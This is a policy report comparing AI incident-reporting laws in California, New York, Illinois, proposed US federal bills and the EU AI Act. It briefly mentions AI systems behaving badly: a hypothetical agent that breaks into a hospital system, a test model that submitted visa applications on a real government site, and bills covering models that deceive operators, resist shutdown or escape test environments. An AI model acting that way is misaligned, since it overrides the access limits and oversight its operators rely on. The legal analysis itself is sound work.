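Narrowing the trigger weakened incident reporting more than losing the audits did. Auditors would have checked whether a developer kept its promises, but the trigger determines which incidents the developer must report. Under the final act, a developer need not tell the state about a theft of weights until someone gets hurt.

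Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee cautioned that some groups may not have had time to update their positions after the latest changes. The Senate accepted the Assembly's version 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom's signing statement called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

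### New York's RAISE Act

New York's bill, which the legislature passed in 2025, also began in a stricter form. That version covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models, and it barred them from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to a summary on the website Granted AI. Violations carried fines of up to $10 million for the first and $30 million for later ones. The bill also required an annual independent audit, with a report to the state's homeland security division, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

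Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, on condition that the legislature pass amendments it had already agreed with her, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She objected that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

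The New York State Senate's text of the amendments repeals the original article and replaces it with one modelled closely on California's. The new article drops the audits and the ban on risky releases, cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of what they were, and uses California's compute and revenue thresholds to determine who is covered. The start date moves from 90 days after enactment to 1 January 2027.

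The amended RAISE Act is still tougher than California's law in several respects. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, but New York gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. That period starts when the company determines or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, and reasonable belief will usually come first. The statute joins the two triggers with "or" and doesn't specify which prevails, so a developer might argue that it can wait for its own formal determination. The state could reply that this would make the reasonable-belief test pointless, and the state's reading seems better.

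New York's act also authorises its office to write rules, and to consider requiring information beyond the four items on the form, including information from after an incident. The office could therefore ask for an explanation of the cause without a new statute. California's act gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable power.

Large developers must also register to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Each must file a statement listing its owners, its offices and three contacts, and pay a share of the state office's costs. The office can fine an unregistered company $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is trivial for a firm of this size. The register may still be useful because the office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. California publishes no such list under its act, so outsiders have to work out which companies the law covers.

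New York's act contains no whistleblower protections, so an employee who thinks a company is hiding an incident must rely on other laws for protection. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. As in California, incident reports are exempt from public records law. The office's first annual report isn't due until January 2028.

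New York has spent the autumn preparing for the RAISE Act. Its new office, DIGIT, made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*) and opened its registration portal on 10 November (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The 72-hour reporting deadline will be of little use if DIGIT has no staff to read the reports, and it isn't yet clear how many people the office will have by January.

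### Illinois's SB 315

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May 2026 and the legislature completed passage on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, saying that Congress and the president should pass something similar but had been unwilling to, Capitol News Illinois reported. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the law as evidence that the states are converging on a common model.

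According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most of the act, including incident reporting, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the duties to publish a framework and undergo audits start a year later.

Illinois also sets a 72-hour deadline, but without New York's ambiguity about when it starts. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the clock starts when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying a formal finding. The developer must send its report to both the state's emergency management and homeland security agency and the attorney general. The attorney general, who can sue, therefore sees the report immediately, whereas in New York the office need only consider passing reports to the attorney general.

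Illinois also adopted the audits that California and New York had dropped. It is the first state to require them, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, give it access to unredacted documents, and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's findings. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result.

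The audits may help incident reporting less than expected, because the auditor checks compliance with the act's section on frameworks and transparency, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. A developer must describe in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor would probably examine that process. But the act doesn't require the auditor to look for incidents that the developer failed to report.

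Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have required reports of more kinds of incidents, but it did not become law. It would have covered theft or accidental release of weights even if no one was injured, and a harmless loss of control if the event showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Large chatbot companies would also have had to report deaths and injuries of minors that their products foreseeably risked causing. Developers would still have had 15 days to report, as in California.

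The state would probably have learned more under that bill than it will under SB 315, because a wider trigger produces reports that developers would otherwise never file, while a 72-hour deadline only brings in the same few reports sooner. Ideally a legislature would choose both, though the combination would also produce more hasty reports about events that turn out to be minor.

### The three acts compared

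The penalties in this table are those for failing to report an incident.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All frontier developers, since 1 January 2026 | All frontier developers whose models have a link to the state, from 1 January 2027 | All frontier developers, from 1 January 2027 |
| Trigger | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same four | Same four |
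| Clock | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records law; anonymised annual report from January 2027 | Exempt; anonymised annual report from January 2028 | Exempt; anonymised annual report by January 2029 |
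| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation; large developers only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; large developers only | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; large developers only |

Suppose Larkfield's hospital accident happens in March 2027 and the company's model operates in all three states. An engineer notices odd traffic on 9 March. At noon on 10 March the engineer traces it to the hospital and learns that a patient there fell ill after a wrong dose. At noon on 12 March the company confirms that its agent was responsible.

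The facts of 10 March probably support a reasonable belief, so Larkfield's report would be due in Illinois by noon on 13 March. The same deadline would apply in New York, unless the state accepted that the period began with the company's determination, in which case Larkfield would have until noon on 15 March. California's deadline would be 25 March if Larkfield discovered the incident on the 10th, or 27 March if it discovered it on the 12th. A company that has already written the Illinois report has little reason to hold back the California one, so developers active in all three states may end up reporting to all of them by the shortest deadline.

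Larkfield would send nearly the same report to four offices, and none of them would have to share information with the others. New York's act lets its office pass reports to "other governmental entities", which seems broad enough to include other states. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This would help most with incidents that look minor in one state's reports but serious when several states compare theirs.

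### Following a federal rule instead

Each act lets a developer follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's. The state must first designate the federal rule, and may do so only if that rule's reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The developer then declares that it will follow the federal rule, and any failure to follow it violates the state act.

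The states set different conditions for developers that comply through a federal rule instead. California doesn't require them to send it anything, so the state could stop receiving incident reports directly. New York requires a copy of each federal report when the developer files it. Illinois will designate a federal rule only if the rule also requires independent audits that cover incident reporting, which Illinois doesn't clearly require of its own auditors. But Illinois also offers the most, since a developer that qualifies counts as complying with the whole act, while in New York it would satisfy only the duty to report incidents.

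A federal "guidance document" can qualify, as can a law or regulation. If a state designated a voluntary federal standard, the standard would become binding on any developer that chose to follow it, and the state's attorney general could seek a fine from a large developer that did not meet it.

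## Why did California's first bill fail, and why is there no US federal duty?

In August 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which had a wider reporting duty than SB 53. The bill, also by Scott Wiener, would have given developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the attorney general. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Members of Congress have proposed several federal reporting requirements, but none has become law.

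### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol, and be able to shut it down completely. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, since nobody can recall weights that are already public. From 2026, developers would also have needed a yearly outside audit.

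The bill defined a safety incident as an event that demonstrably increased the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Nobody had to be hurt, but the event had to be one of the listed kinds, which included theft or escape of the model's weights, a critical failure of the developer's controls, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. The 72-hour reporting deadline ran from when the developer learned of the incident or had facts that supported a reasonable belief in it, which is close to the rule Illinois later adopted.

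If a criminal group had copied Larkfield's weights, SB 1047 would almost certainly have required Larkfield to report it to the attorney general within three days. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to an injury or a catastrophe. It is less clear whether SB 1047 would have covered the hospital accident. One sick patient falls far short of mass casualties, so the state would have had to argue that an agent capable of breaking into a hospital had made something much worse more likely.

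The bill also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model with $300 million of training compute, the maximum would be $30 million for a first violation and $90 million for a later one, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

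### The veto and the replies

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, as did eight California Democrats in Congress. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI. Other opponents feared that the threat of liability would discourage developers from publishing their models' weights, which start-ups and academics rely on. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

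In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill picked out models by size and cost. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used, so strict standards would apply even to a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on better evidence about how AI capabilities were developing. He didn't think California had to wait for Congress, and he didn't single out incident reports for criticism.

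Wiener replied that the veto left companies building advanced AI with no binding restrictions, since voluntary promises are unenforceable and Congress was paralysed. Supporters had also defended the size threshold for sparing start-ups. The bill would have let a state agency revise the threshold from 2027, which partly answers the complaint that it would become outdated.

The objection to a size threshold looks weaker now than it did in 2024, because Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold. The two bills differ mostly in what they demanded. SB 53 has no ban on risky releases, no audit or shutdown requirements, and far smaller fines. Incident reporting was one of the first bill's less controversial parts. An expert group that Newsom convened after the veto recommended a reporting system in June 2025, and SB 53 created one, though with a narrower trigger and a deadline five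 times as long as the first bill's.

### Federal bills before 2026

The federal bills of 2024 would have made incident reporting voluntary. Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis proposed a public database of AI incidents, run by NIST, to which companies could contribute. A House bill from Deborah Ross, Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer also relied on voluntary reports to NIST, and the House science committee approved it that September. Neither bill set a deadline for reporting or a penalty for failing to report.

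In December 2024 a group of senators took a different approach and introduced a bill centred on reviewing powerful models before release. ETO AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) reproduces the bill, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office under a new Commerce Department official. All three bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

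The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the Senate in September 2025, was much tougher but also concentrated on testing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to submit them to the Energy Department for evaluation and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill applies the term "adverse AI incidents" to dangers that the tests should look for, such as loss of control or scheming, and would not set up a standing system for reporting real incidents. Biometric Update quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford, who argues that testing before release needs such a system alongside it because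 no test finds every risk.

### The bills of 2026

The table sets out the main proposals. The penalties are maximums unless it says otherwise.

| Proposal | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Penalty | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two NIST bills (2024) | Voluntary reports | None | NIST | None | One cleared a House committee |
| Hawley–Blumenthal (2025) | No incident duty; mandatory testing | None | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day for avoiding testing | Introduced |
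| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | Safety incidents at large developers | 15 days | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in Commerce | $1 million per violation | Discussion draft |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (June 2026) | Dangerous behaviour or capabilities, weight theft, some near misses | 7 days; Commerce tells Congress within 48 hours if the risk is imminent | Commerce | $2 million per day | Introduced |
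| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Four kinds of critical safety incident, two of them wider than in state law | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Commerce; police in emergencies | $1 million per day | Referred to two House committees |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (2026) | Voluntary reports | None | NIST | None for incidents | Introduced |

Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks, report accidents and submit to audits by licensed outside organisations, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). They would also have to report any potential hazard an auditor found. The draft also covered schools, research and the workforce, and its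 sponsors never formally introduced it, according to Newsweek.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477, 2026), written by Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, has the widest reporting trigger of the group. A developer would have to report if its model tried to deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems. The behaviour would be exempt if a test designed to provoke it was the sole cause and it didn't suggest that the model would act the same way in real use. Developers would also have to report attempted theft of model weights that had a credible chance of success, and some capabilities that nobody has misused yet, such as the ability to materially help people who lack the necessary skills build a biological weapon.

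The bill also covers near misses, but only those in which luck prevented serious harm. Larkfield must file a near-miss report if an attack fails because the attacker was incompetent, but not if its own safeguards stop the attack. This sensibly keeps the number of reports down, but it also loses evidence about which safeguards work.

The seven days start when the developer knows or reasonably believes that something reportable has happened. Commerce can require faster reports when the risk is imminent or ongoing. The department must tell congressional leaders and six committee chairs within 48 hours of receiving such a report.

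Moran's bill is also the only one of these proposals with a broad safe harbour for mandatory incident reports. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, and no government could use the information to regulate that company or bring an enforcement action against it. Officials could still act on a report to prevent a threat to the public, and a court could still hold the company liable on evidence obtained independently. The line between emergency prevention and regulation is unclear. If five reports revealed the same flaw in test environments, Commerce could probably order an urgent fix, but a company might challenge a permanent rule based on its own report.

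**The FRONTIER Act.** Seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte, Trahan and four co-sponsors turned its provisions on frontier models into a separate bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) copies the four kinds of critical safety incident from the state acts but deletes the words about death and injury from two of them. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control. The bill doesn't define loss of control, so a developer could still argue that a brief escape from a test environment doesn't count.

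The new bill also shortened the draft's deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, counted from when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief. If Larkfield had those grounds at noon on 10 March, its report would be due at noon on 13 March, while Moran's bill would give it until 17 March. Each day late would be a separate violation, so a report 30 days late could bring fines of up to $30 million, or $60 million under Moran's bill. Unlike the state acts, the FRONTIER Act would also fine smaller frontier developers.

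Its form requires little more information than California's, although Commerce could add questions by regulation. The section on incident reports gives the department no power to demand a company's records, whereas Moran's bill provides for subpoenas. The FRONTIER Act is stronger in an emergency, because it would let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or in-house use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The suspension could last 45 days at first and then continue for renewable periods of 90 days. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

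Warner's new bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), returns to a voluntary database. It defines a safety incident very broadly, as any event that materially increases the risk of an AI system endangering life, health, property or the environment. This breadth places no burden on companies, because they can choose not to report.

The mandatory part would require a developer to give the National Security Agency access to each frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before launch. A developer in violation would have a week to comply before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The penalty clause needs redrafting because it counts the days on which a model is available without "voluntary security guidance" from the agency, so a company would be fined for lacking guidance that is described as voluntary.

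**The Homeland Security bill.** In July a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced a bill in response to the break-in at Hugging Face. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to turn off a system that the department deemed capable of causing "catastrophic harm". A reporting bill would instead require the company to give notice. The department would still depend on somebody telling it about the danger, so the shutdown power would work better with a reporting duty.

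### How far they got

None of the 2026 proposals came close to passing. PRIA's legislative tracking page, *AI Incident Reporting Act*, shows that by late August Moran had gained two co-sponsors, both Democrats, and the bill had received no votes. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the FRONTIER Act to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee on 23 July, the day it was introduced. A month later, co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia was still pressing for a September committee vote and new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

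Congress passes few bills of any kind in an election year, so five months of slow progress doesn't prove much. But the most developed proposals also share an obstacle.

### The bargain over state law

Federal law overrides state law where Congress intends it to. Congress can set a minimum that states may exceed or a single standard that they may not exceed. Many AI companies would accept some federal duties in return for a single standard. States and their allies ask why states should give up laws they already have.

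Attempts to block state AI laws without offering much in return have gone badly. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Biometric Update notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called a ten-year ban "too blunt". That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so any lasting change has to come from Congress or the courts.

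The June draft would have frozen state regulation of AI model development for three years in exchange for federal duties on the largest developers. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", the Washington Examiner reported, and two union presidents gave the bill a "hard no". Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although three Democrats backed it.

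The FRONTIER Act has a narrower ban on state regulation, covering only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors, enforce their general laws and set rules for their own purchases. But the ban apparently has no expiry date, and Trahan's office says it is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois acts. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and could sue over violations, though a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put theirs on hold.

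The sponsors argue that developers need one set of rules. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Peters, a California Democrat, who prefers uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork." A good reason for national rules is that AI models cross state lines as soon as they go online, and a catastrophe would too. A federal department can also draw on intelligence agencies more easily than California's emergency office can.

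Opponents reply that Congress would stop the only governments that have acted. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, says the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". Although the Alliance for Secure AI Action likes the draft's audits, its Brendan Steinhauser wants states to keep leading. States can also revise their laws faster than Congress can, which matters because a trigger written in 2025 already looks too narrow.

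The patchwork argument is currently weak for incident reporting alone, because a developer can already send nearly the same report to all three states. It would be stronger if the states' rules diverged, and California's may soon do so. The claim that states would get nothing in return also doesn't fit the FRONTIER Act very well. The Act's trigger is wider than any state's, so on paper a federal official would be told about thefts and escapes that no state now has a right to know about.

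The exchange carries two risks, though. Commerce would have up to 180 days after enactment to set up its reporting channel, and if the state duties lapsed at once, developers might have nowhere to report in the meantime. A court could also strike down some of the federal disclosure duties, perhaps as compelled speech, but leave the ban on state laws in force, since no clause in the bill makes the ban depend on those duties. A sentence suspending preemption whenever the federal duties were not in force would deal with both problems.

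Preemption can't fully explain the stalemate. Moran's bill contains no general ban on state reporting laws. It would protect reports submitted under it from state disclosure laws and enforcement, but California could keep its own reporting system. The bill still had only two co-sponsors after two months, possibly in part because the industry has no particular reason to push for a bill without preemption.

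### Audits, cost and secrecy

Some objections would remain even if every state agreed to defer to federal law. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules could expose trade secrets. This objection to disclosure to outsiders would apply equally to a state law, and Illinois has already enacted yearly audits.

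Safety groups have pushed the other way. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes one group's view that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said that without federal staff to pursue violations, the bill is "just words on paper". The FRONTIER Act creates a new under secretary to run the system and charges large developers fees, but the fees are for administering the register of developers, and the bill appropriates no money for anyone to read incident reports.

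The sponsors have tried to limit the burden on smaller firms by tying some duties to revenue and AI spending. Every company that trains a frontier model would have to report incidents. Audits and published frameworks would apply only to developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending across three years. Continuous outside assessment would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, defends these tiers in Obernolte's announcement as a way to spare start-ups "unnecessary federal red tape".

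Companies want their incident reports kept confidential, while consumer groups want the public to learn what went wrong. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would publish nothing about individual incidents and would send Congress and the president a yearly summary without names. Employees could report an incident confidentially through the same channel as the public. But the bill left out the June draft's whistleblower protections, so employees identified by their company would have to rely on other laws for protection.

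These disputes look easier to settle than preemption, because legislators can compromise on how often audits happen or how large fines are. They can also shorten or narrow a ban on state laws, as they did between June and July, but under any version three states would still lose a law they had just passed.

### What the White House did instead

The executive branch acted faster than Congress, but with less legal force. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website, which it had found when its practice version failed to load. Soon afterwards, the White House demanded immediate disclosure through a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Hoefer recounts that the task force also told developers to remedy any harm, and that it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and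 engineering, in charge of designing the reporting process.

The announcement is worded as an obligation, but a task force can impose an enforceable duty on private companies only under a statute that gives the government that power or a contract the company has signed. President Biden's 2023 reporting order, for example, cited the Defense Production Act, but Hoefer mentions no statute behind the October demand and no penalty for ignoring it. A developer might comply anyway, since the government is a large customer and can create other difficulties for it, but this political pressure could disappear if officials' attitudes changed.

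The voluntary practices from NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA are much more detailed than any of the incident forms in state law, but no law requires developers to follow them. The practices include preserving evidence, keeping logs that nobody can alter without detection, reconstructing what the agents did, finding the root cause and strengthening the controls before restarting. They also set up channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies.

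Voluntary guidance can gain legal force later. Congress could write it into a statute, an agency could put it in a contract, or a court could treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. A state could also accept federal guidance in place of its own reporting rule, though the October practices are probably too weak to qualify.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control when the new Congress meets on 3 January. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and its rivals will have to reintroduce them. Democrats proposed other plans in October, when a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *House,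 Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

The new majority probably makes a federal reporting duty more likely and a freeze on state laws without one less likely. But a bill still needs President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and his administration has sought to preempt state laws. So some version of the same bargain seems likely to return.

On 7 December, the first day of the new session, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill to strengthen SB 53. According to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), the bill would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control events like those of the past summer. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, instead of 15 days, and one hour to alert an authority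 if lives were at imminent risk. A report written within an hour can do little more than raise the alarm, but that may be enough in an emergency.

The bill also redefines a large developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, replacing the revenue test. State-assigned evaluators would work inside those companies. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. AB 1 goes further and would let the Office of Emergency Services order them to suspend a model's training, use or release.

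A companion bill from Senator Josh Becker, SB 27, would add something closer to a threat filing. Newsweek reports that developers would publish monthly, independently verified figures on how they divide their computing power among research, serving customers and reducing risk. The state could cap the share for frontier research. Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors both bills, which have been introduced but not yet debated. Newsom's term ends in January, so a new governor will decide whether to sign them.

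If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause unchanged, California would lose AB 1's 24-hour deadline and probably its evaluators, because incident reporting and outside verification are both on the clause's list of subjects that states can't regulate. Emergency orders are not on that list. The bill makes Commerce the only federal body that can suspend a model for imminent catastrophic risk, but the sponsors' summary doesn't mention state shutdown powers. California could therefore end up with the authority to shut down a model but no right to incident reports from its developer.

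## What must AI companies report in the European Union?

The EU AI Act contains two duties to report incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and most of its reports go to national authorities. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, and its reports go to the AI Office. Developers of those models have had to report since August 2025. For high-risk systems, the duty won't start in practice until December 2027, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026 through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

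### What counts as a serious incident

Both duties depend on the definition of a "serious incident" in Article 3, which the European Commission reproduces on its website. It means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
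- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This list is wider than California's in some ways. For example, Larkfield would not have to report the costly loss of hospital billing records to California, but the loss would probably count in the EU as serious harm to property. Unlawful discrimination can also count, while no American state act treats it as a critical safety incident. The word "indirectly" extends the definition to harm that occurs when a person acts on a system's output, such as when a doctor follows its wrong diagnosis.

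In other ways the EU list is narrower. A model that deceives its developer causes a serious incident only if one of the four results follows. Disruption also has to be "irreversible" to count. If an agent blacked out a city and engineers restored the power that evening, the disruption would be serious but arguably reversible, so the company would have to report it only if the blackout had also seriously harmed people, property or the environment, or breached someone's rights.

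### Article 73: high-risk systems

Suppose in 2028 an employer in Madrid uses the Paris recruitment firm's hiring tool and finds that it rejects nearly every applicant over fifty. The recruitment firm is the provider, so it has to report. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the report goes to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that polices products) in the country where the incident occurred, which in this case is Spain.

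As the deployer, the employer has fewer duties under Article 26. It must immediately report a serious incident to the recruitment firm, then to any importer or distributor and the Spanish authority. If it can't reach the firm, it takes over the firm's duties under Article 73. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* reports that the Commission's draft guidance treats a provider as unreachable if it doesn't respond within 24 hours.

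The standard deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but the provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. If the recruitment firm hears about the rejections on 1 March and traces them to its tool on 6 March, it can't wait until 16 March to report.

A company must report a death as soon as it suspects that its AI system was the cause, and within 10 days at the latest. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". A widespread infringement can occur when one operator harms people's collective interests through the same unlawful practice in at least three member states at once. If the tool unlawfully rejected older applicants in Spain, France and Italy, for example, the firm would have two days to report.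 The maker of a system that killed someone could have 10 days, but only if it took that long to suspect the connection.

Under Article 73, the reporting deadline runs from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. The deployer's knowledge probably matters only when the deployer has to file the report itself. On that reading, a provider's deadline does not start when a customer notices the problem and tells nobody.

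The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects evidence in a way no state act does, by giving the authority a chance to ask for a copy of the original system. The provider doesn't need permission to make the change, so it can still fix a dangerous fault quickly.

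The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. National authorities must immediately tell the Commission about every serious incident. If the incident breached fundamental-rights obligations, the authority must also inform the public bodies that enforce those obligations.

**Exceptions.** Under Article 73, makers of AI medical devices have to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device rules already require them to report injuries. The same exception covers providers of listed high-risk systems that must report under equivalent EU laws. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* reports that the draft guidance gives critical infrastructure under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive as an example. If the final guidance keeps this example, the two-day deadline for infrastructure may rarely apply to the companies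 it seems meant for, because they would report disruptions under NIS2 instead.

The Omnibus adds another exception. Companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model report to the AI Office, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If Larkfield sold its own hiring tool and the Madrid problem arose with it, Larkfield would report to the AI Office, which would pass the information to the authority in the country where Larkfield or its legal representative is located. If that country were Ireland, the new clause would not expressly require anyone to tell Spain. The exception doesn't cover systems for critical infrastructure or regulated products, which stay with national authorities.

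### The Commission's draft guidance

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission missed that date and consulted on a draft from 26 September to 7 November. It does not appear to have adopted a final version since.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says the draft makes a previously abstract definition concrete. An "incident or malfunction" could be a misclassification, a large drop in accuracy, downtime or unexpected behaviour, according to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*. But providers would have to report such a fault only if it led to one of the four harms.

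The draft defines reportable breaches of fundamental rights much more narrowly. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that companies would have to report only breaches that significantly interfere with EU Charter rights on a large scale. The examples include discriminatory recruitment systems and credit scoring that excludes people whose names come from certain regions.

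Article 3 doesn't mention scale. If the hiring tool unlawfully rejected a single applicant because of her age, the Act would arguably require a report, but the draft would not. The Commission's reading is practical, since authorities could otherwise receive a report about every unfair rejection. But large-scale discrimination often first shows up as a few individual complaints, and a provider that waits for proof of scale will report late. When discussing its guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

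The European Commission (2025) states that its draft guidance does not cover the reporting duties of developers of general-purpose models.

### Article 55: models with systemic risk

Article 55 requires the developer to track and document serious incidents, and to report relevant information about them and possible corrective measures to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The developer must report "without undue delay", but the article doesn't set a deadline in days.

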